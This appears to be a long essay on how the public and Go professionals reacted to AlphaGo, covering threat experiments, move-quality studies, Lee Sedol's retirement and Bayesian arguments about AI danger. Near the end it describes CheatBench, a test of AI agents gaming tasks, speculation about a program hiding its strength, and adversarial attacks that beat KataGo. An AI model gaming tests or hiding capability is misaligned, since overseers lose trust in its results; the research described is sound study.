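The claim of superiority raised both kinds of threat by about 0.4 standard deviations and lowered support for research by about 0.3 when the robot was the android, but had no clear effect on any rating when it was NAO. Contrary to what the researchers expected, the claim also had no significant effect across the two robots together.

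The findings of Yogeeswaran and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo's win should have caused little alarm by itself, because AlphaGo had no face or body. However, the researchers did not test a machine without a human shape, and such a machine can still seem human, as AlphaGo did to the people interviewed for *Us vs. Them*.

Their experiment could also have missed a modest effect. With around 80 people in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. The contrast in the script was also mild. Many viewers must have known that computers beat humans at chess, so those who heard no comparison may have assumed that the robots were better anyway.

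The measure of realistic threat combined job losses with danger to human safety and wellbeing, so a rise in it could reflect worry about either. People who scored high on this measure also tended to score high on identity threat, but the correlation of 0.65 does not by itself show that the two are a single fear.

*Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) shows that a greater sense of threat to human identity does not always bring more unease. In one of its experiments, participants watched a video about whether very humanlike robots could have conscious minds. Those who heard that they could rated robots as a greater threat to human distinctiveness than those who heard the opposite (5.06 versus 4.08). They did not see a greater threat to safety or jobs, and they expected to feel more comfortable in a shop or restaurant staffed by robots. Participants found the speaker who denied that robots could have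 minds more convincing, but this flaw does not easily explain why the two reactions moved in opposite directions.

People can also have mixed reactions to working with a machine that outperforms them. For a doctoral dissertation at the University of Würzburg, Grundke had 104 people interact with a NAO robot in a laboratory and another 589 interact with a simulated AI online. People felt their status was threatened when the machine did job-relevant tasks better than humans. But those who felt more threatened tended to be more willing to interact positively with the machine, the reverse of what Grundke had expected. They may have seen its ability as useful to them as well as threatening.

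*The effects of perceived Artificial Intelligence's competence on employee's job insecurity* describes an experiment with 214 Korean employees. Those who perceived AI as more competent felt less secure in their jobs, and this made them more cynical about work. The threat is realistic, because an employer may well replace staff with a competent machine.

### Humanlike feelings and inhuman abilities

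Machines can also change how people see one another. In *AI-induced dehumanization*, Kim and McGill (2024) argued that when a machine seems to have feelings, people see it as more like a human. They argued that because people still think the machine has less of a mind than a person does, they come to see people in general as less human too.

Kim and McGill showed 451 people a clip of Atlas, a two-legged robot, either dancing or doing parkour. People in a separate test had attributed more of a mind to the dancing robot. Half the participants also read that Atlas could see infrared, ultraviolet and X-rays. Everyone then rated people in general on a seven-point dehumanisation scale, with items about being cold and mechanical or lacking self-restraint.

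When the robot was not described as having superhuman vision, participants who watched it dance scored higher on dehumanising people (3.32) than those who watched it do parkour (2.99). With the description, the pattern reversed, with scores of 2.83 for dance and 3.16 for parkour. Both gaps are about a third of a standard deviation. Kim and McGill argue that extreme abilities restore a clear boundary between humans and machines, which makes people seem more human by contrast. The reversal remained after they controlled for how threatening participants found the robot, which is evidence against threat as the cause.

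X-ray vision is a poor match for AlphaGo's skill, however, because no human competes at it, whereas people play Go and admire those who do it well. Another of Kim and McGill's experiments is a closer match because it separated thinking from feeling. They described one of three fictitious medical programs to each of 651 people. Dehumanisation averaged 3.12 among people told about a virtual therapist that responded to emotions, 2.92 among those told about a program that made complex diagnoses, and 2.86 among those told about one that only summarised surveys. The small gap between the last two could easily be due to chance.

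An intellectual feat such as AlphaGo's therefore probably does not make people think less of one another. This fits the behavior of the match commentators, who began to call themselves "humans" and treated AlphaGo as a different kind of player. A chatbot that consoles its users might have a different effect, even if it never beats a human champion.

### Fear of catastrophe and support for regulation

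If skill on its own has such weak effects, people may be reacting to something else about a machine. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments, with 2,702 participants, on how people react to a machine's independence and capacity to feel. The researchers invented an assistant called Corion that did calculations, solved problems and searched for information.

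In the first experiment, 254 American adults read either that Corion could turn itself on and choose its own goals or that it could do neither. Corion's skills were the same in both versions. Participants who read about the independent Corion rated its autonomy at 75 out of 100 on average, compared with 12 in the other group. They also agreed more strongly that AI in general may harm people, including future generations, but the difference was small, at about half a point on a seven-point scale (0.28 standard deviations).

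Support for banning advanced forms of AI did not clearly rise. The result is consistent with anything from a slight fall to an increase of 0.7 points, so autonomy may still affect policy views. In the second experiment, 256 people read that Corion either had or lacked senses and emotions. Those told it had them perceived more harm and supported bans more strongly, each by about 0.3 standard deviations. But across all four experiments, sentience had inconsistent effects on perceived threat and policy views, while autonomy raised perceived threat more consistently.

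These findings are weak evidence that public fear tracks actual risk. A machine that chooses its own goals is harder to control, whether or not it has feelings, so it is reasonable for people to worry more about machines that are more independent. AlphaGo did not choose its own goals, so viewers who feared it for acting on its own misunderstood the program.

The "perceived harm" in these experiments can mean many things short of extinction. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) came closer to measuring existential fear. DIZH, a digitalisation programme run by Zurich's universities, describes the study's three online experiments, in which more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain saw different portrayals of AI's risks. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that existential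 warnings raised concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about present harms.

People can thus add a new fear without dropping an old one. The review notes that this finding applies to individuals. Warnings about extinction could still draw money, experts or regulators' attention away from other harms. The experiments also don't show how a display of skill would affect people's fears, because participants received explicit warnings, whereas someone watching a Go match has to make the connection to catastrophe on their own.

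Telling people that powerful AI is near has little effect. In an experiment with 2,440 American adults (UC Merced, *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, 2025), the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave participants one of three dates for job losses caused by "transformative AI", 2026, 2030 or 2060, while a control group saw no forecast. Earlier dates generally did not make people more worried about job losses than later ones. Taken together, the three forecasts increased worry compared with the control group, but they did not increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or public money for retraining.

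An event that merely suggests AI will arrive sooner may therefore have little effect on public opinion. But Menon and Zhang ran their survey in March 2024, according to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*. By then ChatGPT had been in the news for more than a year, and many participants must have heard such forecasts before, whereas AlphaGo's win was news to almost everyone. Participants may also have doubted a date they read in an unfamiliar survey, while nobody could doubt the score of AlphaGo's match in Seoul.

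Experiments have given mixed results on whether perceived threat changes what people want governments to do. Yogeeswaran and colleagues found less support for research when a humanlike robot claimed to outperform people, but forecasts of job losses did not change people's policy views. A government could be mistaken to read public worry as a demand for regulation.

### From a short survey to a live match

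Participants may also give the answers they think a researcher wants, which psychologists call a demand effect. Cha and colleagues told the students in their 2019 experiment that the project was about competition between humans and machines, and then asked whether a machine threatened human rationality, so the students could easily have guessed what was being tested. Pauketat and colleagues recruited more carefully, advertising only a "Social Science Study", but participants who read a page about an AI that obeys nobody and then answered questions about harmful AI may still have guessed the purpose.

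Santoro and Monin used one of their studies to examine whether their results arose only because participants gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Such guessing is also less of a problem when the outcome has no obvious connection with the machine. In one of Kim and McGill's experiments, 280 people read that AI was either good or poor at understanding emotions. After also reading about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses, they chose whether to receive an Amazon or a Costco gift card if they won a draw. The Amazon card was chosen by 65% of those who had read that AI was good at understanding emotions and 52% of the others. Few participants would have guessed how the two parts were related. No comparable experiment has tested whether a machine's victory makes people spend money or effort on protecting themselves.

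Most of these studies also took place in a single sitting, and participants answered questions straight after the text or video. The studies can show that a reaction occurs, but not whether it lasts until the next day. They therefore can't resolve the timing test, which requires distinguishing a passing scare from a lasting change of mind.

Watching a live match could provoke a stronger or weaker reaction than reading a page of text. The defeat in Seoul was real, involved a man whom many viewers admired, and took place over a week in which people could discuss it with friends, all of which could add to the alarm. But viewers also saw Lee win a game and heard experts explain the program's mistakes, whereas Corion's readers got a short list of facts that gave them no reason for doubt.

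Even a live setting is of limited use without a comparison group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that asked the audience at a Harvard event how large existential risk from AI was and how much priority it deserved. Attendees had chosen to come, and they heard arguments about the risk instead of watching a machine win. Grundke's laboratory study used a real robot, but it measured status at work.

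Researchers could still run a better experiment on AlphaGo. They could find people who know little about the match and show some of them a film of it, and others a film of two human champions playing. They could then ask both groups about extinction, jobs and human worth, immediately and again a month later. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Corion's independence had on perceived harm, they would need about 200 people in each group at the final survey. The surprise would be hard to recreate, though, because participants today already live with machines that do far more than play Go.

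## What happened to Go players after the defeat

Participants in most of the experiments answered within minutes of reading about a machine. Professional Go players have had ten years to get used to machines that play better than they do, and databases hold most of their important games, so researchers can compare the fears of 2016 with what followed.

Some people feared that Go would lose its meaning. Before the match, Park Chimoon of the Korea Baduk Association hoped that a win by Lee Sedol would preserve the game's mysteries. Minocher studied newsletters of the American Go Association and 837 posts on the Reddit forum r/baduk from 2016 to 2020, and describes a player who lost interest because AI had mastered the game.

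The masters' authority also seemed at risk. Another forum member pointed out that top professionals had always been the best available guide to good play, and that a stronger program could take over that role. If a free program plays better than any champion, sponsors could also stop paying for tournaments and pupils could stop paying teachers.

### Seventy years of professional moves

The longest record of how professionals play comes from Shin, Kim and colleagues, in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, published in 2023. They examined the first 60 moves of professional games from 1950 to 2021, more than 5.8 million moves in all. KataGo, an open-source program far stronger than any human, chose its own move in each position and estimated the chance of winning after its move and after the player's. The researchers scored each human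 move as follows:

decision quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

If KataGo's move would win 55% of the time and the player's move 52%, the player scores 97.

The quality of Go players' decisions hardly changed between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's win and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017. The analysis accounted for differences between individual players, so the rise does not simply reflect a more talented generation.

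Shin and colleagues also measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody had played before. If the first nine moves matched an earlier game and the tenth did not, the tenth was the new move. This move tended to come later as the record of past games grew. After 2016 and 2017 it came earlier again, which means players were departing from past games sooner.

The table shows how the quality of these new moves and of all other moves changed, in percentage points of win rate. The baseline is the quality of other moves before superhuman AI.

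| Type of move | Before superhuman AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| Other moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| First new move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 |

A gain of 0.6 points is small for one move, but a player makes about 30 of the first 60 moves, so the difference adds up. New moves improved most: they used to be clearly worse than other moves and are now almost as good.

The paper's title suggests that novelty caused the improvement, which is harder to show than the improvement itself. Each game has only one first new move, so better new moves can directly explain only a small part of the overall improvement. They may have led to better positions later, but Shin and colleagues leave the cause to future research.

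Shin and colleagues found evidence that players did more than memorise the machine's moves. About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60% improved as well. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99% of games had left all known sequences by move 21, which makes memorising the right answer practically impossible. Players also responded better when an opponent had just departed from KataGo's preferred line. The rise in novelty remained even after the researchers added 600,000 machine-generated moves to the historical record, which made a move copied from a program less likely to count as new.

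These tests make pure memorisation unlikely. Players may still have learned a program's general habits and applied them to unfamiliar positions, but most teachers would call that learning. A more serious worry is that KataGo may be biased towards the style that players have picked up from similar programs. Its evaluations still deserve weight because that style wins games.

### The defeat and the software

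Professionals learned less from AlphaGo than from the programs that followed it. DeepMind published a paper on its method but never released the program. The first publicly available program to surpass the best humans was an updated version of Leela, which came out in February 2017, almost a year after Lee's defeat.

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, analysed 749,190 moves from professional games between 2015 and 2019. They looked mainly at the first 30 moves of each game and evaluated them with another program, Leela Zero. Before February 2017, a professional's move lowered the chance of winning by an average of 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's best move. Afterwards the gap shrank by 0.76 points, or about 30%. Play had previously improved by only about 0.007 points a quarter. The players' moves also began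 to match the program's first choice more often. The study found a similar improvement to the one Shin and colleagues reported, but with a different database and program, which makes the earlier finding more credible.

South Korea's military service provides a further check, because conscripts had no access to Go programs. *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) used 1.3 million moves to compare conscripted professionals with other professionals. According to Minocher's summary, watching AlphaGo's moves had not been enough for players to improve, but those with access to open-source programs improved once they could see how the machine evaluated a position, while those without access did not. Conscripts presumably also had less time for Go, which could account for some of the difference.

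Go players helped build some of this software. In October 2017 Gian-Carlo Pascutto, the developer of Leela, wanted to reproduce AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo that had learned without human games. He calculated that this would take about 1,700 years on ordinary hardware, so he asked for volunteers. They contributed computing time and game records, and by February 2021 their program, Leela Zero, had played more than 21 million games against itself. Minocher sees this as evidence that players were more than a frightened or enchanted audience. Players had asked early on what AlphaGo could do for Go, and had hoped for help with endgames, practice problems and reviewing their own games. Leela Zero gave them this help, which DeepMind's program had not done directly.

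Minocher's sources probably make the community look more resilient than it was. The forum is mostly American and in English, while most professionals live in East Asia. People who gave up Go after the match also had little reason to keep posting there.

### Who learned most

Choi and colleagues divided professional players at the median age of 27 and found that the younger group improved by 0.20 to 0.27 percentage points more than the older group. They attribute this to younger players being more open to new technology and better at using it. But they had no record of who used a program or for how long, so younger players may instead have had more time to study.

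In an earlier draft, *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021), Choi, Kim and colleagues also compared countries. Chinese and South Korean professionals improved by 0.23 to 0.32 points more than Japanese professionals. China and South Korea had hosted AlphaGo's victories and shown more interest in the program. On a scale where China's Google searches for AlphaGo in 2016 and 2017 scored 100, South Korea scored 97 and Japan 5. Whatever alarm the victories caused, it did not keep players away from AI.

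The evidence on skill is mixed. Choi and colleagues found that professionals at every level improved, and that weaker ones gained more from AI. Seoul Shinmun's *Lee Sedol on the tenth anniversary of the AlphaGo match* (2026) reports a July lecture in which Lee argued that AI had widened the gap, because the best players make better use of it. Both may be right. The study concentrates on the opening, which is the easiest part of the game to prepare at home, and ends in 2019. Weaker professionals could have caught up in the opening while the strongest pulled further ahead in the complicated fighting that follows.

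### More new moves, fewer openings

The way games now begin gives some support to the fear that machines would make Go less interesting. Players have long used standard patterns, called joseki, for the first exchanges in a corner. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) tracked these patterns in professional games from 2003 to 2021, defining each as the first eight alternating moves in a corner.

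For about 15 years the four most popular patterns made up 8 to 13% of those played. After Leela's release, the top four's share rose to as much as 37%. The old favourites quickly disappeared, and a pattern that professionals had almost never played reached 18.7%. Choi and colleagues also calculated the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which here is the chance that two patterns picked at random are the same. It rose from about 1 in 200 to 1 in 20.

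The strongest players converged most on the same patterns. In 2021, the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those played by the bottom tenth. In 2003, the same ten patterns had made up less than 5% in either group. Choi and colleagues think top players copy the programs more because they understand the moves better. The programs show a move's chance of winning but not the reason for it, so knowing how to continue takes great skill.

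This is compatible with the rise in novelty that Shin and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things. A corner pattern can be common even when the position on the whole board is new. Professionals also abandoned their old habits and largely agreed on the replacements, many of which hardly anyone had used before 2017.

The loss of personal style is mostly in the opening, where some fans enjoyed recognising a master by the first few moves. Players now spend less time on standard patterns and more on the later stages, where preparation is of little use, so fans who watch for the fighting may enjoy the games more.

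### Lee Sedol's retirement

Lee retired in 2019, three years after the match. The Star's *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns*, a reprint of a 2024 New York Times interview, quotes his explanation: "I could no longer enjoy the game. So I retired." He had seen Go as an art and an expression of personality, and said losing to AI felt like the collapse of his entire world.

Lee gave a fuller account in an August 2026 interview with the Korean newspaper Financial News, *I too lost my job to AI* (Yeon Ji-an, 2026). He had wanted to advance the game and inspire others by showing them a way forward, but he could no longer do that once professionals had to understand and follow AI. He said that an art should have no correct answers, but that players now studied from what was effectively an answer sheet.

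Lee laughingly called himself the first person to lose his job to AI, but no machine took his place in a tournament. His older brother, Lee Sang Hoon, was still a professional in 2024 and trained with AI like his colleagues. Lee Sedol lost his reason for playing, which makes his case a clearer example of identity threat than of unemployment. His age may also have played a part, since he was nearly 34 when Leela came out, which put him in the half of the profession that learned less from the new programs. He now lectures about AI, so he has told this story many times and may have simplified it.

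His later views are mixed rather than fearful. In 2024 he expected AI to destroy some jobs and create others, and worried more that people had stopped admiring creativity and originality. By 2026 he was teaching at UNIST and had written books and designed board games, but he said he was still looking for his main occupation. He told Yeon he would certainly play AlphaGo again, because it was an honour to be its first great opponent, though he wished he had prepared better. He saw no need for young people to despair about AI, even as more companies stopped hiring new graduates.

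### Whether people still pay for human Go

In July 2026, ten years after the defeat, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one in Seoul with a head start of two stones. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* called this a surprising and encouraging sign of human ability. But according to Guancha's *Given two stones, the world's top-ranked Korean player beats AI* (2026), the head start put him 18.5 points ahead at the start of the deciding game, with a 99% chance of winning by the kind of estimate the program makes.

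The organisers also limited the machine's thinking time. *Korean Go player Shin Jin-seo overcomes KataGo* (Yangcheng Evening News, 2026) reports that Shin had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. Many in the Go world had thought that winning one game would be a success. Shin still lost the first game badly, but he won the second, which *Shin Jin-seo surpasses AI with two stones* (Cheon Byeong-hyeok, 2026) describes as the first victory by any professional over KataGo in an official game.

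In 2015 the best programs needed four or five extra stones to beat a top professional. By 2026 the best human needed two extra stones to beat a program, and still had to avoid complicated fights. At a commercial event that year, Shin Jin-seo received a luxury car and 250 million won, including his match fees. Sponsors were still willing to pay for a human player ten years after machines had become better.

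Ordinary tournaments also continued to support the leading professionals after programs became superhuman. In 2020 Shin Jin-seo won about $921,000 in prize money and Japan's Iyama Yuta about $1.18 million, according to Choi and colleagues. These figures do not cover the players ranked in the hundreds, who were never rich, or show whether the top incomes would have been higher without AI.

The number of amateur players is an unreliable measure of AI's effect on Go. Korea had been losing players since the 1990s, long before AlphaGo, and the enthusiasm for Go lessons in March 2016 may have been brief. To estimate AI's effect, researchers would need to know how fast the number of players was already falling and whether that rate changed after 2016 or 2017.

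Go teachers face more direct competition from AI, because a program can now review a pupil's game immediately. But it cannot easily explain its choices in words. Minocher found that amateurs who trained with Leela Zero still asked stronger players for explanations, and some paid for lessons. Lee's Go academy for children had about a dozen branches in 2024. Teachers who mainly pointed out mistakes have probably lost more business than those who explain ideas or keep young children interested.

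Cheating is a clearer harm. A player with a hidden phone can now get better advice than any champion could give, and tournaments have introduced warnings and restrictions. Cheating could also distort the research, since Choi and colleagues treated better moves as evidence of learning because the rules ban programs during play. But their results fit honest preparation better than widespread cheating, because the gains were largest in the opening and a cheat would want help throughout the game.

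### Chess after 1997

Chess went through a similar change earlier. Computers were helping players improve even before Deep Blue. Chess computers reached Western Europe from 1977 but Soviet players only from 1989, and Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, used this gap to find that the machines made up for a shortage of human training partners. When programs later surpassed everyone, people kept playing chess and watching human champions. Grandmasters interviewed by the American Go Association about this history told Go players not to be afraid, but to expect changes. Weak and middling players could now get accurate analysis from a computer, so they depended less on masters. A member of r/baduk also noted that the two leading programs of the time played in very different styles, so machine superiority had not reduced chess to one correct way of playing. This is encouraging for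 Go, although chess is far more popular worldwide and may find sponsors more easily.

### Why Go is a weak guide to other work

The fear that masters would lose their authority was the most accurate. Professionals now check their judgement against a program, and a champion's opinion no longer settles which move is best. The fear that Go would lose its meaning came true for Lee and at least some amateurs, but not for the many professionals who kept studying and found better moves. Neither reaction is clearly a mistake, because each depended on what the person wanted from the game. Someone who played to discover the truth about Go lost more than someone who played to beat a rival. The difference also fits the experiments in which people responded to AI by valuing distinctively human traits more.

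Fears for Go players' livelihoods look exaggerated for the leading players, and there is too little evidence to judge for everyone else. But the leading players' survival does not show that accountants' or translators' jobs are safe, because Go tournaments sell a contest between people. Their rules exclude machines, and a final between two KataGo programs would have better moves but probably a much smaller audience. A company that needs a contract translated wants only the translation, so it will use a machine if the result is good enough and cheaper.

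Choi and colleagues chose Go partly because they wanted to study how professionals learn from AI in a setting where the machine does not do the job itself. Their results may apply to other work that people must still do themselves, perhaps because the law requires a human decision. The results offer little evidence about what happens when an employer is free to choose between a person and a machine.

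When all professional Go players improve, half of them still lose each round, and there are no more prizes to win than before. In many other jobs, higher productivity can lower prices and attract more customers, so AI could do more good there than it has in Go.

Some work in these games resembles ordinary employment. One chess grandmaster recalled that he might once have had seven or eight players helping him prepare, but could now do the analysis with a computer. A computer could replace the helpers because he needed only their analysis, whereas spectators wanted to see the grandmaster himself.

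## What a display of skill reveals about danger

People outside the Go world who became afraid in 2016 inferred from AlphaGo's win over the champion that it was dangerous. That inference requires several steps that a match score cannot establish.

### From the champion's defeat to danger

A machine that beats a champion at a harmless game is dangerous to the public only if five things are true. It must be highly skilled, and its skill must carry over to tasks where it could hurt people. It must be able to act in the world. It or its user must have harmful aims. And the safeguards must be too weak to stop it.

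| Premise | Support from AlphaGo in March 2016 |
|---|---|
| High skill | Strong, for Go |
| Generality | None for the program, some for its training methods |
| Ability to act in the world | None: it chose moves, and a person placed the stones |
| Harmful aims or misuse | None: its training rewarded winning at Go, and a malicious user could do little with it except cheat |
| Inadequate safeguards | Unknown, because a Go program needs hardly any |

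All five premises must hold, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose an observer gives each premise a 50% chance, assuming that the ones above it in the table hold. The chance that all five hold is then 0.5⁵, or about 3%. A win over the champion can raise the chance of high skill to 100%, which doubles the overall chance to about 6%. Any further increase must come from evidence about the other premises. For AlphaGo, the chance of generality was close to zero, so the overall chance was too.

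Several of AlphaGo's games looked even to professionals until late on, so some viewers may have suspected it of hiding its strength. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has long warned that superhuman AI could be catastrophic, but he doubted that AlphaGo was hiding anything. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016), he suggested that the program maximised its chance of winning regardless of the margin, so it had no reason to build a visible lead. He thought it probably had no model of humans and played as if its opponent were another AlphaGo.

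A program that plays Go today may be able to do more than choose moves. *CheatBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents game their tasks, includes 20 Go positions that an agent must win against the program KataGo. The agent can read files and send requests to other software, so the test disables web browsing and keeps the reference solutions where the agent cannot see them. These precautions would have been pointless with AlphaGo, which could only choose moves.

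Whether a Go-playing program can do other things matters in this argument only because Go is harmless. A program that could find flaws in banking software better than any human would be dangerous even if it could do nothing else.

### Two conclusions from one win

A worried viewer of the match could have concluded that AlphaGo was dangerous, or that dangerous systems were nearer than people had thought. The evidence for the second conclusion is much stronger, and Bayes' rule gives a rough estimate of how much stronger.

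Suppose that at the start of 2016 an observer thought there was a 10% chance that AI was advancing fast, meaning fast enough to produce dangerous systems within a few decades. Suppose also that such an early win at Go was 2.5 times as likely if progress was fast as if it was not, for example 50% against 20%. Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × 2.5 = (10/90) × 2.5 ≈ 0.28

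Odds of 0.28 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.28/1.28, or about 22%, so the observer should roughly double the estimate. These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the ratio of 2.5. A ratio of 1.5 would give 14%, and a ratio of 10 would give 53%.

The same calculation barely changes the estimated chance that AlphaGo itself could cause a catastrophe. Suppose the observer had put that chance at one in a million before the match. A harmless Go program was about as likely to beat Lee Sedol as a dangerous one, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the estimate stays about the same. Even a ratio of 2.5 would raise it to only 2.5 in a million.

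Faster progress would also not necessarily lead to disaster. If the observer puts the probability of catastrophe at 20% when progress is fast and 5% when it is not, the match raises their overall estimate from 6.5% to 8.3%. A viewer who concluded that catastrophe was now likely must have started with very different beliefs or reacted to something other than the evidence.

There are reasons to keep the ratio fairly low. Irpan (2016) argued on his blog, the day after the news of Fan Hui's defeat, that the result was less surprising than it seemed. By 2014 a neural network trained on expert games could already predict 55.2% of moves. Its developers had tried to combine it with a search through future moves, but the computation took too long. Irpan thought the remaining steps were clear, and DeepMind had carried them out. AlphaGo also used more computing power than earlier programs, so part of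 its success reflected Google's resources rather than the state of AI in general.

The specialists' forecast of another ten years supports a higher ratio, because it suggests they had misjudged what their own methods could do. But anyone who had already changed their mind in January, when the first result came out, should have counted only the additional surprise of the March win, because counting both wins in full would use much of the same evidence twice.

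### How specialists read the win

Stuart Russell told Conn that, in broad outline, nothing in AlphaGo's design was radically new. Researchers had proposed searching through a game's moves in 1913, neural networks in the 1940s and learning from rewards in the 1950s. Russell concluded from AlphaGo's success that "the techniques may be more powerful than we thought". If known techniques were enough for Go, they might be enough for other things that people believed required a new idea.

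Russell had also hoped that Go would force researchers to build a program that breaks a large problem into parts, since an AI would probably have to do this in the real world. AlphaGo won without doing this, so its success was evidence that existing methods were strong, but it left open whether a machine could plan in a setting much messier than a Go board.

Victoria Krakovna, a machine learning researcher and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of powerful technologies, told Conn that large advances could come from combining existing components in the right way. She thought general AI might need fewer further breakthroughs than people had believed. Conn also found that AI researchers did not expect AlphaGo to lead to humanity's destruction any time soon, and even the most impressed specialists were talking about later systems.

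Yudkowsky's reading was more alarming. In a January 2016 comment, which user-inactivated copied to the forum Hubski, he wrote that AlphaGo was a sign that little time remained, unlike Deep Blue's win at chess or robotic cars. He was less concerned about the program than about the implication that human intelligence "is not that complicated" and that current algorithms had reached some of its foundations.

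In March, Yudkowsky added an argument about speed. AlphaGo had gone from beating Fan Hui to beating Lee in five months. He inferred that AI might spend very little time at roughly human level, so people could have little warning before it passed them. He also thought a single company with a good idea could leap far ahead of everyone else, as DeepMind had done with Go.

In *How big a deal is this?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that Yudkowsky's argument about human intelligence "proves too much". When programs first beat professionals at checkers or chess, someone could have argued in the same way that searching through many possibilities was the foundation of intelligence and that everything else was engineering. That would have been wrong, so the commenter was suspicious of the same reasoning about Go. The commenter added that board games may fascinate people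 because they are so unlike the rest of life.

In *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?*, the computer scientist Michael Nielsen answered part of this objection. He explained that Deep Blue judged chess positions using more than 8,000 factors, many of which relied on detailed knowledge of chess. One adjusted the value of a rook stuck behind a pawn of its own colour, depending on whether the pawn could move out of the way. Such knowledge was of little use outside chess. AlphaGo instead learned to judge positions from examples and from playing itself. DeepMind had already used a neural network to learn 49 Atari video games, and other researchers had used one to redraw photographs in the style of Van Gogh. If a method works on such different tasks, its success at Go is better evidence about AI in general than Deep Blue's success at chess.

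Nielsen also warned that "intuition" covers many different abilities, and that a network with one of them may be hopeless at another. Computers could already do logic, and AlphaGo seemed to have intuition, but that didn't mean computers now had everything a general intelligence needs.

The sceptics focused on this gap. In an essay excerpted in Afflictor's *The Go Journey Is Still Not Over*, the psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out that AlphaGo combined neural networks with older search techniques. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel agreed that journalists were wrong to credit deep learning alone. Marcus doubted that AlphaGo's knowledge would transfer easily, and thought the real question was whether the technology could work outside games. Gleiser thought this would be very hard, because the rules outside a game are often loose and surprises are common. He concluded that people could "sleep in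 peace for the foreseeable future" while they worked on safeguards.

In Scientific American, *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* called the computer's win at Go a decisive step towards AI overtaking natural intelligence. In the same magazine, *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse* argued that specialised machines will eventually win at any well-defined task, because they have no abilities that the task doesn't need. A hoe, for example, digs better than a hand but cannot hold a spear. If this is right, a machine's victory at one task is almost a sign that it can do little else.

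### What became of AlphaGo's methods

The part of AlphaGo that mattered most for later AI was probably reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and adjusts itself towards whatever earns a reward. Developers of general-purpose language models later trained them in the same order as AlphaGo, first to imitate humans and then to earn rewards. OpenAI built the first ChatGPT on a model that had learned to predict human writing, then used reinforcement learning to make it give answers that human raters preferred. From 2024, OpenAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and others used reinforcement learning to make models much better at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check many of the answers.

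Russell and Nielsen therefore look right about the methods. The 2016 match was good evidence that learning from rewards would matter far beyond Go.

But these models owe most of their generality to training on enormous amounts of text, which AlphaGo did not have. Most of them use a transformer, a type of network that researchers introduced in 2017, a year after the match. Krakovna may have been right that fewer breakthroughs remained than people thought, but at least one important breakthrough was still to come. The sceptics were also right that AlphaGo could not be applied outside games as it was. Its technology became useful there only in combination with other ideas, though this happened sooner than Gleiser's remark about peaceful sleep suggests.

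Skill at Go turned out to be a poor measure of general ability. *TsuGO* (2026) tested language models on life-and-death problems, a common exercise in which the player works out whether a group of stones can survive. The models knew the vocabulary of Go, but when they failed, they often overlooked the right line of play, settled for a weak one, or lost track of which stones were on the board. A general-purpose model can therefore be far more capable than AlphaGo in most respects and still fail standard Go problems.

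Mathematics did not fit the earlier argument that specialised machines should outperform general ones at well-defined tasks, even though a proof is about as well defined as a task can be. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion thought that AlphaGo's approach would suit automated theorem proving but that the necessary training data did not exist. Nielsen wondered whether machines might soon learn some of the judgement that goes into writing proofs. In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof, which combined a language model with the reinforcement learning method behind AlphaZero, solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Two years later a mathematician used a general-purpose model, not a specialised one, to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

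Yudkowsky's predictions have a mixed record. AI did pass human experts quickly in several fields, but no single company has pulled far ahead of the others as DeepMind did in Go. In late 2026, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI, working separately, both reported finding weaknesses in cryptography.

### Superhuman programs with blind spots

AlphaGo's loss in the fourth game made Yudkowsky doubt some of what he had written. He had compared spotting the program's mistakes to spotting an exploitable pattern in share prices with the naked eye. Afterwards he suggested that AlphaGo was "superhuman with bugs", and that people might be able to exploit a machine's flaws for longer than he had thought.

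Later research supports that second view. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues, including Russell, trained programs solely to beat KataGo, a Go program that many professionals now study with. An attacking program could query KataGo's network for its response to any position, but could not see the network's weights. It played KataGo repeatedly and learned only from its own moves.

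The first attack to work was a trick that led KataGo to treat the game as settled and pass. The attacking program then passed too, which ended the game, and won on points under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not look ahead. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early, the attack lost all 1,000 games.

The researchers trained another attacker against the repaired program, and it found a deeper flaw. The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. This cyclic attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting far stronger than any human. Giving KataGo more time helped only somewhat. It still lost 72% of 50 games when it examined 10 million positions per move, which would take over an hour a move on a powerful home computer. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above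 99% for most of the game, and often dropped only one move before it lost the ring.

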